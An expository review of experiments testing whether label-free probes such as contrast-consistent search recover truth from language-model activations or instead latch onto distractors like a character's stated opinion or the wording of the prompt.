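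Farquhar and colleagues assigned Alice's view at random, so the supposed expert is right only about half the time, and a probe that always matches her view is also only about 50% accurate.

All the label-free methods predicted Alice's view accurately and failed to predict the sentiment. CCS also varied less than it had with the random words, and its results across seeds no longer fell into two clusters. The sentiment was still present in the activations. Along the three main directions of variation, the activations formed two large groups by Alice's view, each with subgroups by the review's sentiment.

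This experiment avoids one weakness of the banana test, because the plain and modified prompts both end with the answer word and the researchers can measure at the same kind of token. The prompts still differ in more than the opinion. The plain one never mentions Alice and ends with a claim about the review ("the sentiment of this example is positive"), while the modified one ends with a claim about what a speaker thinks. That change of wording could explain some of the lost accuracy on sentiment, but not the high accuracy on Alice's view, since her view is random and appears in only one sentence.

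The algebra is the same as for "Banana" and "Shed", except that Alice's view, V, replaces the added word. A probe can reach a low loss by tracking L·V, the product of the answer word and her view.

Suppose a review is positive but Alice thinks it is negative. A probe that follows L·V might output 0.1 for the text ending in "positive" and 0.9 for the text ending in "negative". The probabilities sum to one, and the loss is only 0.01. The averaged answer is ½ (0.1 + (1 − 0.9)) = 0.1, which means "negative", as Alice said.

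Unlike in the banana test, a model has an obvious reason to compute L·V here. Rohin Shah made this point in the comments on Marks's post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, arguing that it is useful for a language model to represent what is "true according to Alice", and that this feature is nowhere near as strange as the exclusive-or of "true" and "banana". Marks agreed, and thought that researchers might be able to manage distractors like "true according to Alice", though not arbitrary combinations of features. The usefulness of L·V could explain why CCS followed Alice more reliably than the random words, but that is a guess.

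### Other datasets, other layers and a more insistent Alice

Farquhar and colleagues repeated the test on BoolQ, where Alice thinks the answer is "true" or "false", and on DBpedia, where she thinks it is "choice 1" or "choice 2". They also ran all three datasets on T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL. The results were similar, and the label-free probes most often recovered Alice's view. This was also true on DBpedia, where the random words had mostly not affected the principal-component and k-means probes on Chinchilla.

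The choice of layer made little difference either, as the probes predicted Alice's view at every layer tested. A probe on an early layer might have avoided the distraction if Chinchilla had computed the sentiment in its early layers and incorporated Alice's view only later. Layer 30, which the main experiments used, was also often a good choice for the plain prompts, so an unlucky choice of layer does not explain the result.

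T5-FLAN-XXL, the instruction-tuned model, was again the most resistant. A single mention of Alice's opinion had too little effect on it, so the reported results use five mentions. Even with five, its CCS results were more split across seeds than those of the other models.

Farquhar and colleagues varied how many times the prompt states Alice's opinion, from zero to seven. The first mention is "Alice thinks it is positive", and later ones include "She says it's clearly positive" and "She says definitely positive". One mention was enough for the probes on Chinchilla and T5-11B to recover her opinion. The probes on T5-FLAN-XXL recovered it only after more mentions, which the researchers again suspect is due to instruction tuning.

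A reader learns Alice's opinion from a single mention, so repeating it adds no information. If a probe on T5-FLAN-XXL follows her opinion only after several mentions, it is presumably responding to how much of the text the opinion takes up, which fits the view that label-free probes learn whatever is most prominent. The added sentences aren't purely repetition, though. In one of them, Alice "is sure you also think" the same, which pressures the speaker to agree without adding anything about her own opinion.

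### Belief, matching words or the expected answer

The prompt contains an answer word in Alice's opinion and another at the end, and the probes may detect only whether these two words match, rather than what Alice believes. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this simpler explanation fits their data equally well.

| Alice's word | Answer word | Would Alice agree? | Same word? |
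|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | yes | yes |
| positive | negative | no | no |
| negative | positive | no | no |
| negative | negative | yes | yes |

The last two columns are identical, so a probe that follows one must also follow the other. More reviews, more seeds or another layer would not separate them. The other datasets don't separate them either, because "choice 1" also appears in both places on DBpedia, and on BoolQ the two words differ only in a capital letter. Repeating the opinion doesn't help, because it only adds more copies of the same word.

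Vikrant Varma, a co-author, raised another possibility in a podcast interview (Filan, 2024). Filan asked how much of the result came from describing Alice as an expert. Varma didn't know, and no published variant of the DeepMind prompt removes the description. He was more concerned that the prompt nudges the model to answer in Alice's voice. The probe might then be learning which word the model expects next, without the model computing Alice's belief at all. If everyone copies Alice, the person who begins "I think it is" will probably copy her too, so the expected word is hers. Adding the expected word to the table would give another column with the same entries.

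A similar doubt applies to probes trained with labels. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) lists as a limitation that its truth probes, trained on factual statements, "may track coherence or likelihood" instead of belief. A text in which the speaker agrees with an admired expert is more coherent and more likely than one where the speaker contradicts her without explanation.

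Unlike word matching, this explanation can be checked by asking the model for its own answer, without changing the prompt. The 2023 paper compares the probes' answers with the correct labels and with Alice's view, but not with the model's output. Laurito and colleagues later repeated the test on smaller models and found a weaker effect on the probes. They also recorded the models' outputs. Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft, still classified 92% of the reviews correctly with Alice's opinion in the prompt, so it can't have been copying her. It is unknown whether Chinchilla would have copied her.

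The last sentence, "I think it is positive", is a claim about the speaker, and the prompt implies that the speaker copies Alice. The sentence is then literally true whenever it matches her view, whatever the review's sentiment. A defender of CCS could say that the probe found the truth about a different claim from the one the researchers intended.

Filan suggested that in the banana test the probe attaches the wrong claim to the answer word, whereas with a character's opinion it attaches the right claim but picks up the wrong person's belief about it. Varma preferred to see the two cases as part of a spectrum. In his view, a model combines the answer word with many other things in the text, such as the content of the review, a character's belief or the presence of a particular word, and a probe may pick up any of these combinations.

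The distinction hardly matters to someone who wants to use the probe, because the probe missed the sentiment whichever explanation is right. Varma added that even the 2022 results were weak evidence that CCS can find the truth when the output is misleading. To be confident that a probe does more than predict the next word, one would want it to beat the model's own answers by a large margin, but CCS had beaten them by a modest margin on average.

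Whether the probes track Alice's beliefs or only match words affects whether a better method could avoid the problem. Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods with stricter consistency conditions to avoid trivial distractors like "Banana", but not the beliefs of characters, because those beliefs are consistent too. One example of a stricter condition is the check on compound statements that Burns and colleagues described in an appendix. If Alice thinks that one review is positive and another is negative, she should reject the claim that both are positive. A probe that tracks her beliefs could pass this check. A probe that compares words would have nothing to compare, since Alice has expressed no view on the compound claim. If the probes were only matching words, a stricter method might escape this distractor, and the experiment would provide little evidence about simulated beliefs.

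### How to separate belief from matching words

Stating Alice's view by negation in half of the prompts, so that "Alice thinks it is not negative" stands for a positive opinion, would help distinguish a probe that matches words from one that tracks her belief. The first would match her view only on the ordinary prompts, for an accuracy of 50%, while the second would match it on both kinds. Testing Filan's question about expertise would require only a prompt that introduces Alice without praising her.

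Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, study how language models keep a character's belief apart from the facts. Their design is more thorough, with texts written so that copying a word would not be enough. In one type of text, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. The model then completes a sentence about what color Carol thinks the cup is. Each color appears once, and the order of the painters is random, so neither copying a color nor choosing the most recent one reliably gives the right answer. The model has to work out Carol's belief from what she saw, because the text never states it.

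Changing which painter Carol saw changed the model's answer in 99% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B and 99.5% for Mistral-7B. Steele and colleagues also used texts that state the belief outright, as the Alice prompt does. In those texts, adding a sentence about what the character could see changed none of Qwen's answers and only 5% of Mistral's. The models' answers therefore depend on different parts of the text when a belief is stated than when it must be inferred, and an experiment that uses only stated beliefs cannot show that a model has inferred anything.

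One of their controls shows how misleading a single stated value can be. They asked a model with 3 billion parameters what one person thinks another person believes. When the text contained two colors, the model was right 28% of the time, worse than choosing between them at random. With only one color, it was right 94% of the time, because repeating that color was enough. The Alice prompt is closer to the one-color case, since it gives only one opinion.

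Two more controls used by Steele and colleagues would also work with the Alice prompt. They follow the same text with different final sentences, one about what Anna thinks and another about what is true. Ending the Alice prompt with a claim about the review itself would give the speaker less reason to copy Alice. They also replaced "believes" with "reckons" and "is convinced", and found that the part of the activations they had identified in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct played the same role with each wording. They located that part by training on known answers, so their results do not show what a label-free probe would find in such texts.

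Some later evidence suggests that matching the answer word isn't the whole explanation. In an experiment by Canavan and colleagues, a professor endorses a numerical answer to a maths problem but never uses either of the two answer words, "True" and "False". Most methods still lost more than ten points of accuracy. A probe could still benefit if the model matched the professor's number with the number in one of the proposed solutions, but that takes more than comparing two copies of one word.

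### The anti-capitalist Alice

In the third DeepMind experiment, the prompt never states Alice's opinion of the text being classified. Farquhar and colleagues again used DBpedia, which sorts texts into fourteen categories, such as company, animal or film. Each question offers the right category and a randomly chosen wrong one. Before the question, the prompt shows Alice answering three others, about a rock album, an audio company and a drinks company.

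In the control version, Alice answers all three correctly. In the modified version, she recognises the album but gives the wrong answer for both companies, and the prompt describes her as an anti-capitalist who avoids the word "company". The new text and its two choices follow this introduction, and one prompt in the contrast pair ends with Alice saying "Choice 1", the other with "Choice 2". The introduction is the same for every question, with no inserted word that varies between questions, so a probe can match Alice's answers only if the model distinguishes texts about companies from other texts.

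Half of the texts were about companies, which makes it harder to choose the probe's sign. Alice is wrong about every company and right about everything else, so a probe that follows her perfectly scores 50% overall whichever way it is read. Farquhar and colleagues therefore chose the sign using only the texts that were not about companies. An ideal probe of each kind would then get these scores:

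| What the probe follows | Accuracy on companies | Accuracy on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| The correct category | 100% | 100% |
| Alice's answers | 0% | 100% |
| Something unrelated | about 50% | about 50% |

A probe that had failed to learn the task would be right about half the time on companies, so one that is wrong almost every time must be sensitive to the correct answer and reverse it.

With the control prompt, the probes were accurate on companies and on other topics. With the anti-capitalist prompt, almost half of the CCS seeds gave Alice's answers on companies, and the rest mostly gave the correct category. CCS remained accurate on the other topics.

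The principal-component and k-means probes were less affected and stayed accurate on companies, but Farquhar and colleagues argue that these methods are still sensitive to the prompt. When they plotted the activations along the three main directions of variation, the modified prompt produced four distinct clusters, divided by which choice was correct and by whether the text was about a company. The division by company was more pronounced than with the control prompt, and they suggest that a probe might have classified the texts by it and so recovered Alice's opinion.

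The plot is weaker evidence than this suggests, because separating companies from other topics is not the same as following Alice. A probe that only separated topics would give the same answer for every company, whether "company" was the first choice or the second, and would match Alice's answer only half the time. Her answer depends on both the topic and which choice is correct. She says "Choice 1" if that is correct and the topic is not a company, or if "Choice 2" is correct and the topic is a company. This is another exclusive-or, and a linear probe can follow it only if the four clusters do not lie at the corners of a flat rectangle. The CCS seeds that gave Alice's answers are better evidence than the clusters that a direction for her answers existed.

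The effect did not appear in either T5 model. With either prompt on T5-11B, CCS scored much higher on companies than on other topics, where its accuracy was about 60%. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the probe had mostly learned to recognise companies and could not tell the other thirteen categories apart. A rough calculation supports this. When the right answer is not "company", the wrong choice is "company" one time in thirteen. A probe that could only detect companies would get those questions right and half of the rest, or 1/13 + ½ · 12/13 ≈ 54%.

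On T5-FLAN-XXL, the probes were accurate on all topics with both prompts. The greatest variation corresponded to the correct choice, and the next greatest to whether the text was about a company. Farquhar and colleagues think it was partly luck that this order was not reversed. They suspect that a more insistent prompt would have changed the result, but left that to future work. The finding that a probe gives Alice's answers even when her view of the text is not stated therefore rests on one method and one model. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce it on three smaller models.

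### What Alice says and what she believes

Even on Chinchilla, the paper's name for this experiment, "implicit opinion", overstates how implicit the opinion is. The prompt describes Alice's habit in detail, and after the second worked example it adds "In the next example she won't say Company". A nearly identical sentence follows the third example, immediately before the question that the probe is tested on. The model only has to recognise a company and choose the other option, so it does not need to infer an anti-capitalist's outlook from Alice's earlier answers.

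Alice doesn't seem to hold a false belief either. According to the prompt, she wants to avoid "company" even when it would be the usual answer, and she "always says the wrong answer" on that topic because she dislikes capitalism. Nothing in the prompt suggests that she mistakes a drinks company for an album. If anything, she knows the right category and refuses to name it. The CCS seeds that followed her recovered what she would say, which differs from what she believes.

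The result is even harder to interpret because both halves of the contrast pair are claims about Alice's answer. If a text is about a company and "company" is the first choice, the sentence in which Alice says "Choice 2" is a correct prediction of her behavior. A probe that marks this sentence as true is arguably right, but the researchers score it as wrong because their labels refer to the topic of the text.

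This makes the experiment weaker evidence that CCS misses the truth, but it does not make CCS a practical tool, because some seeds produced probes for a question about the text, others produced probes for a question about Alice, and the loss can't be used to tell them apart.

Laurito and colleagues also recorded the model's outputs. With the anti-capitalist prompt, Mistral-7B's own accuracy on companies fell from 96% to 39%, so the model often answered as Alice would. Their CCS and principal-component probes on the same model stayed mostly accurate. In that case the probes recovered the right answer from a model that was giving the wrong one, as CCS was meant to do, and were not simply predicting the next word.

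### The search for a political group's beliefs

The DeepMind team also tried to find beliefs that no prompt had spelled out. Varma illustrated their worry to Filan with a text containing a statement that Republicans would endorse and Democrats would not, from which the model may infer what kind of person is writing. If the next statement is false but Republicans would also endorse it, the activations might represent both its falsehood and the Republican view of it. Both features satisfy the consistency condition, and it is unclear which would be more salient.

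To test something like this, the team built a dataset of statements that implied a political stance associated with certain mistaken beliefs. They hoped to show clearly that CCS would discover those beliefs, but they got many probes that were inaccurate and inconsistent with one another. Varma told Filan that several attempts to find more interesting failures of CCS had ended this way. The team looked at how the probes had sorted the examples but struggled to work out what each group had in common.

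They considered several reasons for the failure. The hypothesis might be wrong. Chinchilla, a model from March 2022, might have been too weak to notice the political pattern, which they thought moderately likely. They thought a bug in their code was about as likely. They had spent long enough on the experiment that they expected to have found any obvious bugs, but the results were too erratic to rule one out. They also thought it likely that the probes had not found robust directions. They were sure that some probes had failed to generalize from the training data to the separate examples used to interpret them, and this alone may explain the failure.

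Of these reasons, a bug or a failure to carry over would make the experiment uninformative, while the absence of any robust direction would count against the idea that a group's beliefs are prominent enough for CCS to find. Canavan and colleagues later found that, on a set of political statements, most methods followed political leaning more closely than factual correctness, even when the question in the prompt was about correctness. This makes the idea somewhat more plausible, although whether a statement leans left or right is a simpler matter than what people on the left or right would believe about it.

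The team attributed much of the failure to messy results, and it lowered their confidence only a little. Most of them still put the probability that the original hypothesis was correct at about 90–95%, and one put it at 75%. Their confidence must rest mostly on a general argument, which Farquhar and colleagues also make in the paper. Predicting internet text is easier for a model that represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, so a large model probably has many such features. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't show that a label-free probe would pick out one of those beliefs when the prompt does not announce it, and the one experiment designed to test that did not work.

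## An instruction to answer like a careful professor

In their fourth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues tested whether the probes' accuracy depended on the wording of the prompt, a choice that everyone who trains a probe has to make. They added no distractor and compared three prompts for the same task, any of which a researcher might naturally use.

### Three prompts for one task

The questions come from TruthfulQA, a difficult dataset built around common misconceptions that language models tend to repeat. Each question comes with true and false answers, and the researchers inserted one at random into the prompt. The probe has to judge whether that answer is true.

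The default prompt contains the question, the answer and a request to say whether the answer is true or false. It ends with "True" in one half of the contrast pair and "False" in the other. The "literal" prompt is the same but begins with an instruction to interpret each question literally and as a question about the real world, to research each answer carefully "without falling prey to any common myths", and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The "professor" prompt contains the same instruction but presents it as one that a Professor Smith received.

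Farquhar and colleagues copied the professor text word for word from TruthfulQA, which had found that it improved the answers models generate. Because they copied it, they could not shape the prompt, even unintentionally, toward the result they expected.

The literal prompt keeps the instruction but removes Professor Smith, to test whether naming a character matters. Given the Alice experiments, the professor prompt could improve results because the probe finds the beliefs of Professor Smith, who happens to be well informed. The literal prompt is only a partial control, because a model might simulate a careful person answering even when the prompt names nobody. No prompt mentions the professor without the instruction, so the effect of the character alone is also unknown.

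### What changed with the wording

On Chinchilla-70B, the probes did poorly with the default prompt. Both longer prompts raised accuracy, especially for the principal-component and k-means probes. Since the literal prompt was enough, the improvement did not depend on naming a professor. Along the activations' three main directions of variation, true and false answers formed no visible groups with the default prompt and somewhat clearer groups with either longer prompt.

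The evidence from the T5 models is weaker. Farquhar and colleagues call the differences between prompts "less systematic" in the main text, though a caption in the appendix describes the pattern as the same in all models. Most probes performed at chance on T5-11B, so any pattern would be hard to see. On T5-FLAN-XXL, the only clear difference they point out is that k-means did better with the professor prompt. The finding therefore rests mainly on Chinchilla, as does the result with the anti-capitalist Alice. Laurito and colleagues later tried the same three prompts on another dataset, CommonClaim.

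Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the probes are sensitive to "irrelevant aspects of a prompt", because a method that detected knowledge should not need an instruction to read questions literally. They also draw a broader conclusion about CCS, whose loss was supposed to give a principled reason to expect truth. The loss does not determine the prompt, and here the prompt made a large difference to accuracy. Finding out which of the three prompts works best requires labels, so without them even an accurate probe may owe its accuracy to a choice of prompt that nobody could have justified in advance.

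### Is the instruction irrelevant?

A defender of CCS could reply that the instruction changes the model's computation and the probe only reads the result. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that CCS works only if the model judges a text while processing it. If the instruction makes Chinchilla evaluate answers that it would otherwise process as ordinary text, the probe should become more accurate. The earlier finding that the professor text improves generated answers supports this reply, because it involved no probe.

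The instruction also clarifies the question. Suppose the question is what happens to people who break a mirror, and the proposed answer is seven years of bad luck. This is correct as a description of the superstition but false as a claim about the world. TruthfulQA's labels use the second reading, which the instruction explicitly specifies, so calling the instruction irrelevant seems too strong.

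The default prompt, however, already asks whether the answer is true or false. The position of that request may matter. Chinchilla computes each token's activations from the text up to that point, so it has processed the question and answer before it reaches the words "true or false". The literal instruction comes first and can affect everything after it. T5's encoder, where the researchers took their activations, uses the whole text at every position, so the order should matter less. That would fit the weaker results on the T5 models, but T5-11B did so badly on this task that the comparison is weak evidence.

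A labelled probe could help decide between the two explanations. If its accuracy on new questions rose with the instruction, the model would be representing truth in a more accessible form. If its accuracy stayed the same while the label-free probes improved, the instruction would have changed only how prominent truth was among the other features. The DeepMind results cannot settle this because the researchers scored their labelled probe, logistic regression, only on its training data.

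I think the reply is at least partly right, but it gives limited help to someone without labels. The literal prompt describes the task better, so one could reasonably choose it before seeing any results, which makes the choice less arbitrary than Farquhar and colleagues suggest. But a prompt that describes the task well may not make truth the most prominent feature, and a user without labels can't check whether it has.

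### Asking a model to judge a statement

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) tested more directly whether an instruction changes how a model represents truth. They gave models statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", either alone or after the question "Is the following correct?". They trained linear probes on labelled data at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

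In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes for the two prompts were nearly at right angles on simple facts about cities. Two probes can point in such different directions and still classify the same data well, because with 4,096 numbers in each activation and about 1,100 training examples, many directions will separate the true statements from the false ones.

A better test is to train a probe with one prompt and use it with the other. Probes trained on bare statements did much worse at certain layers when the question came before simple facts or their negations. The drop was consistently large on statements that require counting, such as how many cities in a list are in Germany. It was smaller for arithmetic probes. One prompt ends in a full stop and the other in a colon, but Poulis and colleagues got consistent results when both ended in a full stop, at least in the layers where truth becomes readable.

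The instruction also helped probes transfer from arithmetic to facts about cities. A probe trained on sums with two operations, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", transferred only weakly when the statements stood alone. When an instruction preceded both the sums and the city statements, its average score was 0.96. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For sums with one operation, the score rose from 0.96 to 1.0.

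This supports the idea that asking for an evaluation changes the model's computation and can make a single truth direction useful for more tasks. A probe trained without such a request may therefore fail on prompts that include one. But differently worded instructions produced probes that pointed in similar directions, so the exact wording may matter less than whether the prompt asks for an evaluation.

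That makes the TruthfulQA result harder to explain, because all three of its prompts include a question. One possible explanation is that Poulis and colleagues used labels, so their probes could work even if truth was not prominent. Two prompts could share a truth direction but differ in how prominent it is.

### A prefix full of wrong answers

If a careful instruction can help a probe, misleading text might harm it. Burns and colleagues tested this in 2022 by putting absurd answers before each question. They reasoned that a model trained to imitate text would continue the pattern and give wrong answers even if it represented the correct ones internally.

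The percentages below are averages over all datasets and wordings. "Own answers" are the calibrated zero-shot answers. The averages again leave out T0.

| Model | Own answers, no prefix | Own answers, prefix | CCS, no prefix | CCS, prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 65.6 | 62.1 | 62.2 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 75.5 | 78.5 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 59.2 | 61.7 | 61.2 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 56.0 | 71.5 | 73.2 |
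| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 70.9 | 82.1 | 83.8 |
| Average | 67.2 | 65.4 | 71.2 | 71.2 |

CCS held up better than the models' own answers on average, but almost entirely because of UnifiedQA. Without that model, the average accuracy of the models' own answers barely changed under the misleading prompt, going from 63.9% to 64.1%. Since the prompt did not mislead the remaining models on average, their results cannot show that CCS withstands a misleading prompt. On DeBERTa, CCS lost about three points, while the model's own answers lost less than one.

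How the prefix affected the model is unclear even for UnifiedQA. Burns and colleagues looked at the words to which the model gave the highest probability after a film review. Without the prefix, the top words were "positive" and "negative". The prefix made both less likely relative to other words, and many of the top candidates were then numbers, apparently because several answers in the prefix are numbers. Burns and colleagues saw this as some evidence that the model was imitating the false text. It could equally have been imitating the form of the answers, which would explain why a prefix with correct answers had much the same effect.

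### Why the two results are compatible

Burns and colleagues (2022) found that CCS was steady when the prompt got worse, and Farquhar and colleagues (2023) found that it improved when the prompt got better. Both findings can be true because the first study compared CCS with the model's own answers, while the second compared the same probes with different prompts. CCS can vary less than the model's answers and still vary, as it did across wordings in the 2022 results.

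The tasks also differed. UnifiedQA's probes were already right 82% of the time without the prefix, so truth was presumably prominent enough in its activations to weaken somewhat without another feature overtaking it. On TruthfulQA with the default prompt, true and false answers did not form separate groups, so a modest change in the activations could decide which feature a label-free probe found.

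In another test from 2022 that fits this explanation, even a drastic change of wording made little difference on an easy task. Burns and colleagues moved the answer word to the start of the prompt ("The following movie review expresses a positive sentiment"), before an Amazon review. They used DeBERTa without the extra training on inference questions it had in their main tests. CCS still reached 93.7%, almost the same as with the usual prompts and the extra training, while a method based on the model's outputs got 71.6%.

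Unlike "Banana" and "Shed", the wrong answers and the professor's instructions are the same for every question. They therefore do not divide the dataset into groups, and normalisation removes anything they add equally to all the activations. They can affect the probe only by changing how the model processes each question and answer. The 2022 prefix may have had little effect on this processing in UnifiedQA's encoder. It evidently had more effect in the decoder, where CCS accuracy fell.

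### One template or several

Training on many wordings at once might reduce sensitivity to wording, because their quirks could cancel out. Burns and colleagues had done this, while Farquhar and colleagues used a single template, which might have caused the problem they found. They compared the two approaches on the film reviews, BoolQ and DBpedia, and found no major difference. A single template was slightly worse on BoolQ for Chinchilla and T5-11B. It was slightly better on DBpedia for T5-11B and on the film reviews for Chinchilla, where it also varied less between seeds.

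So the use of one template probably does not explain the results with random words and Alice, which involve the same three datasets. The check did not include TruthfulQA, where the wording mattered most. Averaging over several templates might not have helped there, because it would not add an instruction like the professor's if none of the templates had one.

### Truth directions that move with the context

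Farquhar and colleagues' standard is that a probe for knowledge should not react to irrelevant text. This is easier to apply when the added text is plainly irrelevant, as in a test from *Truth-value judgment in language models*. The researchers gave models a claim, such as that New York has its shortest days in December, after a premise that supports or contradicts it. In other versions, they replaced the premise with an unrelated one or with random characters. They tested two Llama-2 models and two versions of OLMo-7B, one of them instruction-tuned.

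A relevant premise should change the probe's output, and it did. A probe on Llama-2-7B, trained with labels on claims without premises, gave an average probability of 0.50 for a claim alone, 0.78 after a supporting premise and 0.24 after a contradicting one. But random characters changed the output 1.04 times as much as a relevant premise did, and an unrelated premise changed it 0.90 times as much.

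CCS did not train reliably on these data, so the researchers designed a label-free variant that looks for a plane in which the two halves of each pair mirror one another. When this probe was trained without premises, the ratios were 1.04 for random characters and 1.22 for unrelated premises. These ratios overstate the problem, because relevant premises also had little effect on that probe. Training with premises lowered the ratios to 0.56 and 0.67, which is still high for text that has no bearing on the claim. These results are clearer evidence of sensitivity to irrelevant context than the professor prompt results, because the professor instruction is relevant to the task.

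In the later layers of OLMo, the probes depended more on whether the text called a premise correct or incorrect after instruction tuning. The researchers suggest that tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own evaluation. T5-FLAN-XXL had seemed to show the opposite, since Alice's opinion affected it less than the untuned T5. But the two results come from different models, and the OLMo result concerns assertions about facts rather than a character's opinion.

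The study also offers some support for truth probes. When the researchers shifted Llama-2-13B's activations for a premise along the truth direction, the probability of the claim that followed changed in the expected way, by up to about ten percentage points. The model therefore seems to use information along that direction when it draws inferences. A probe's accuracy alone could not show this.

In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured how far the truth direction moves when the prompt includes a relevant passage. For each statement, they subtracted the activations for a false response from those for a true one, once with the passage and once without, and compared the two difference vectors. They used four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and texts that included fact-checks, film synopses and legal bills.

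The vectors with and without the passage were almost at right angles in the early layers and most similar, though never identical, in the middle ones, around layer 15 in the two larger models. Passages that contradicted what a model had learned turned the vector most. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they turned it 13 to 22 degrees further than random or unrelated text did. Passages that agreed with the model's knowledge turned it anywhere from about 10 degrees less to 2.5 degrees more than random or unrelated text did.

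Adarsh and colleagues also measured the squared length of the vectors, which matters for label-free probes because variance grows with the square of the distance between true and false. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, adding a passage increased the squared length by 6% to 34% on seven of the eight sets of statements. Results for the other models were mixed, and in Mistral-Nemo-12B it fell by 15% on one set of political claims. If instructions have a similar effect, they could make truth more salient without changing the information stored in the model, which is one possible explanation for the better clusters with the professor prompt. But unlike the professor's instruction, these passages supplied information about the statements.

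The "truth vectors" also capture something besides truth. Each one compares a prompt that tells the model to support a statement with one that tells it to refute the same statement. CCS subtracts the average for each kind of prompt, but Adarsh and colleagues do not, so part of each vector reflects the response the model is about to give rather than whether the statement is true.

Longer contexts can have a larger effect. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that information a model represents as factual at the start of a conversation can be represented as non-factual by the end, and vice versa. This happened to information relevant to the conversation, while representations of generic facts mostly stayed the same, so a researcher who tested a probe only on generic facts could miss the change. The probe's output would look the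 same whether the model had revised its own view or was following a role set up by the conversation, such as a historical figure the user asked it to play.

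## Why the probe follows the direction of greatest variance

Unlike CCS, the principal-component probe chooses its direction by variance alone and ignores consistency. If the consistency condition were the reason CCS finds the truth, CCS should clearly outperform the simpler probe, but it mostly doesn't when activations are taken at the answer word.

### What the consistency condition adds

According to Farquhar and colleagues, Scott Emmons pointed out in 2023 that the principal-component probe had been roughly 97–98% as effective as CCS in the 2022 experiments. This suggests that much of CCS's effectiveness comes from the contrast pairs and little from the consistency condition.

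The averages in the current version of the paper by Burns and colleagues give a ratio of 98.5%. A ratio of accuracies flatters the weaker method, because guessing already scores 50%. Counting only the points above 50%, the principal-component probe gained 20.1 and CCS 21.2, which is a ratio of 95%. The gap also differs between models:

| Model | CCS (%) | Principal-component probe (%) | Bimodal salience search (%) |
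|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 62.1 | 65.7 | 63.6 |
| DeBERTa | 78.5 | 77.0 | 77.9 |
| GPT-J | 61.7 | 60.8 | 61.9 |
| T5 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 67.4 |
| UnifiedQA | 82.1 | 78.8 | 80.0 |
| T0 (not in the averages) | 77.6 | 65.3 | 79.0 |

CCS has an advantage of about three points on T5 and UnifiedQA. It beats the principal-component probe by twelve points on T0, but the bimodal search does better still without using the consistency loss. On Chinchilla with the plain prompts, Farquhar and colleagues found that the principal-component and k-means probes generally did as well as CCS or better, and varied less between seeds.

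The methods are also more alike than their descriptions suggest. The averaged answer of a CCS probe is above 0.5 exactly when p(x⁺) is larger than p(x⁻). The sigmoid function always rises, and both halves share the constant b, so this happens exactly when

θ·(φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻)) > 0

A linear CCS probe answers questions by splitting the pair differences at zero along a direction θ. The principal-component probe applies the same rule, so the two methods can differ only in θ.

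### Do the two probes make the same mistakes?

Two methods can have the same accuracy but answer different questions correctly. Farquhar and colleagues therefore counted how often CCS and the principal-component probe gave the same answer, averaging over ten CCS seeds.

Raw agreement means little, because two accurate methods will often agree simply by both being right. The researchers compared it with the agreement expected from independent classifiers, whose mistakes have nothing to do with each other. If the accuracies are a and b, both are right with probability ab and both are wrong with probability (1 − a)(1 − b). With only two possible answers, two wrong classifiers also agree, so the expected agreement is

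ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Two independent classifiers that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of questions (0.64 + 0.04). If one is right only half the time, they would be expected to agree on 50%, however good the other is.

CCS and the principal-component probe agreed more than this in every case. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the consistency condition has little effect. They add that if two methods with such different motivations behave alike, the results may also indicate how future methods will behave.

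But agreement can easily exceed the independence baseline. Some questions are harder than others, so any two probes that track the truth imperfectly will tend to get the same ones wrong. A probe trained with labels would probably also agree with CCS more often than independence predicts. A more informative baseline would be the agreement between two CCS probes trained from different seeds. The Alice experiment is better evidence that the methods share something other than truth, because both followed her random opinion instead of the reviews.

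### Variance contains confidence and consistency

Laurito and colleagues explain the similarity with a short piece of algebra, which Schouten and Bloem credit to Nora Belrose and co-authors. Take any direction θ and write s⁺ = θ·φ̃(x⁺) and s⁻ = θ·φ̃(x⁻) for the scores of the two halves of a pair. With E for the average over all pairs, the variance of the difference is

Var(s⁺ − s⁻) = E[(s⁺ − s⁻)²] − (E[s⁺] − E[s⁻])²

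Normalisation has already made both averages zero, so the last term vanishes. Expanding the square leaves

Var(s⁺ − s⁻) = E[(s⁺)²] + E[(s⁻)²] − 2E[s⁺s⁻]

The two squared terms measure confidence. They are large when the scores are far from zero, where the sigmoid gives probabilities near 0 or 1. The remaining term, −2E[s⁺s⁻], measures consistency. It is positive when the two scores in a pair usually have opposite signs, as they should for a statement and its negation.

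Some made-up directions show how the parts combine. In every row except the second, half the pairs have the scores before "or" and half have the scores after it. In the second row, the four combinations of signs are equally common.

| Scores of the two halves | Confidence part | Consistency part | Variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1 or −1, +1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| ±1, ±1, unrelated | 2 | 0 | 2 |
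| +1, +1 or −1, −1 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| +0.5, −0.5 or −0.5, +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| +10, +9 or −10, −9 | 181 | −180 | 1 |

The top row could be truth, as in the example of cats and whales, but it could equally be the product of the answer word with "Banana" or with Alice's view. If the two members of each pair differ strongly and consistently along a direction, that direction has high variance and a low CCS loss. Laurito and colleagues conclude that a CCS probe will favour such salient features.

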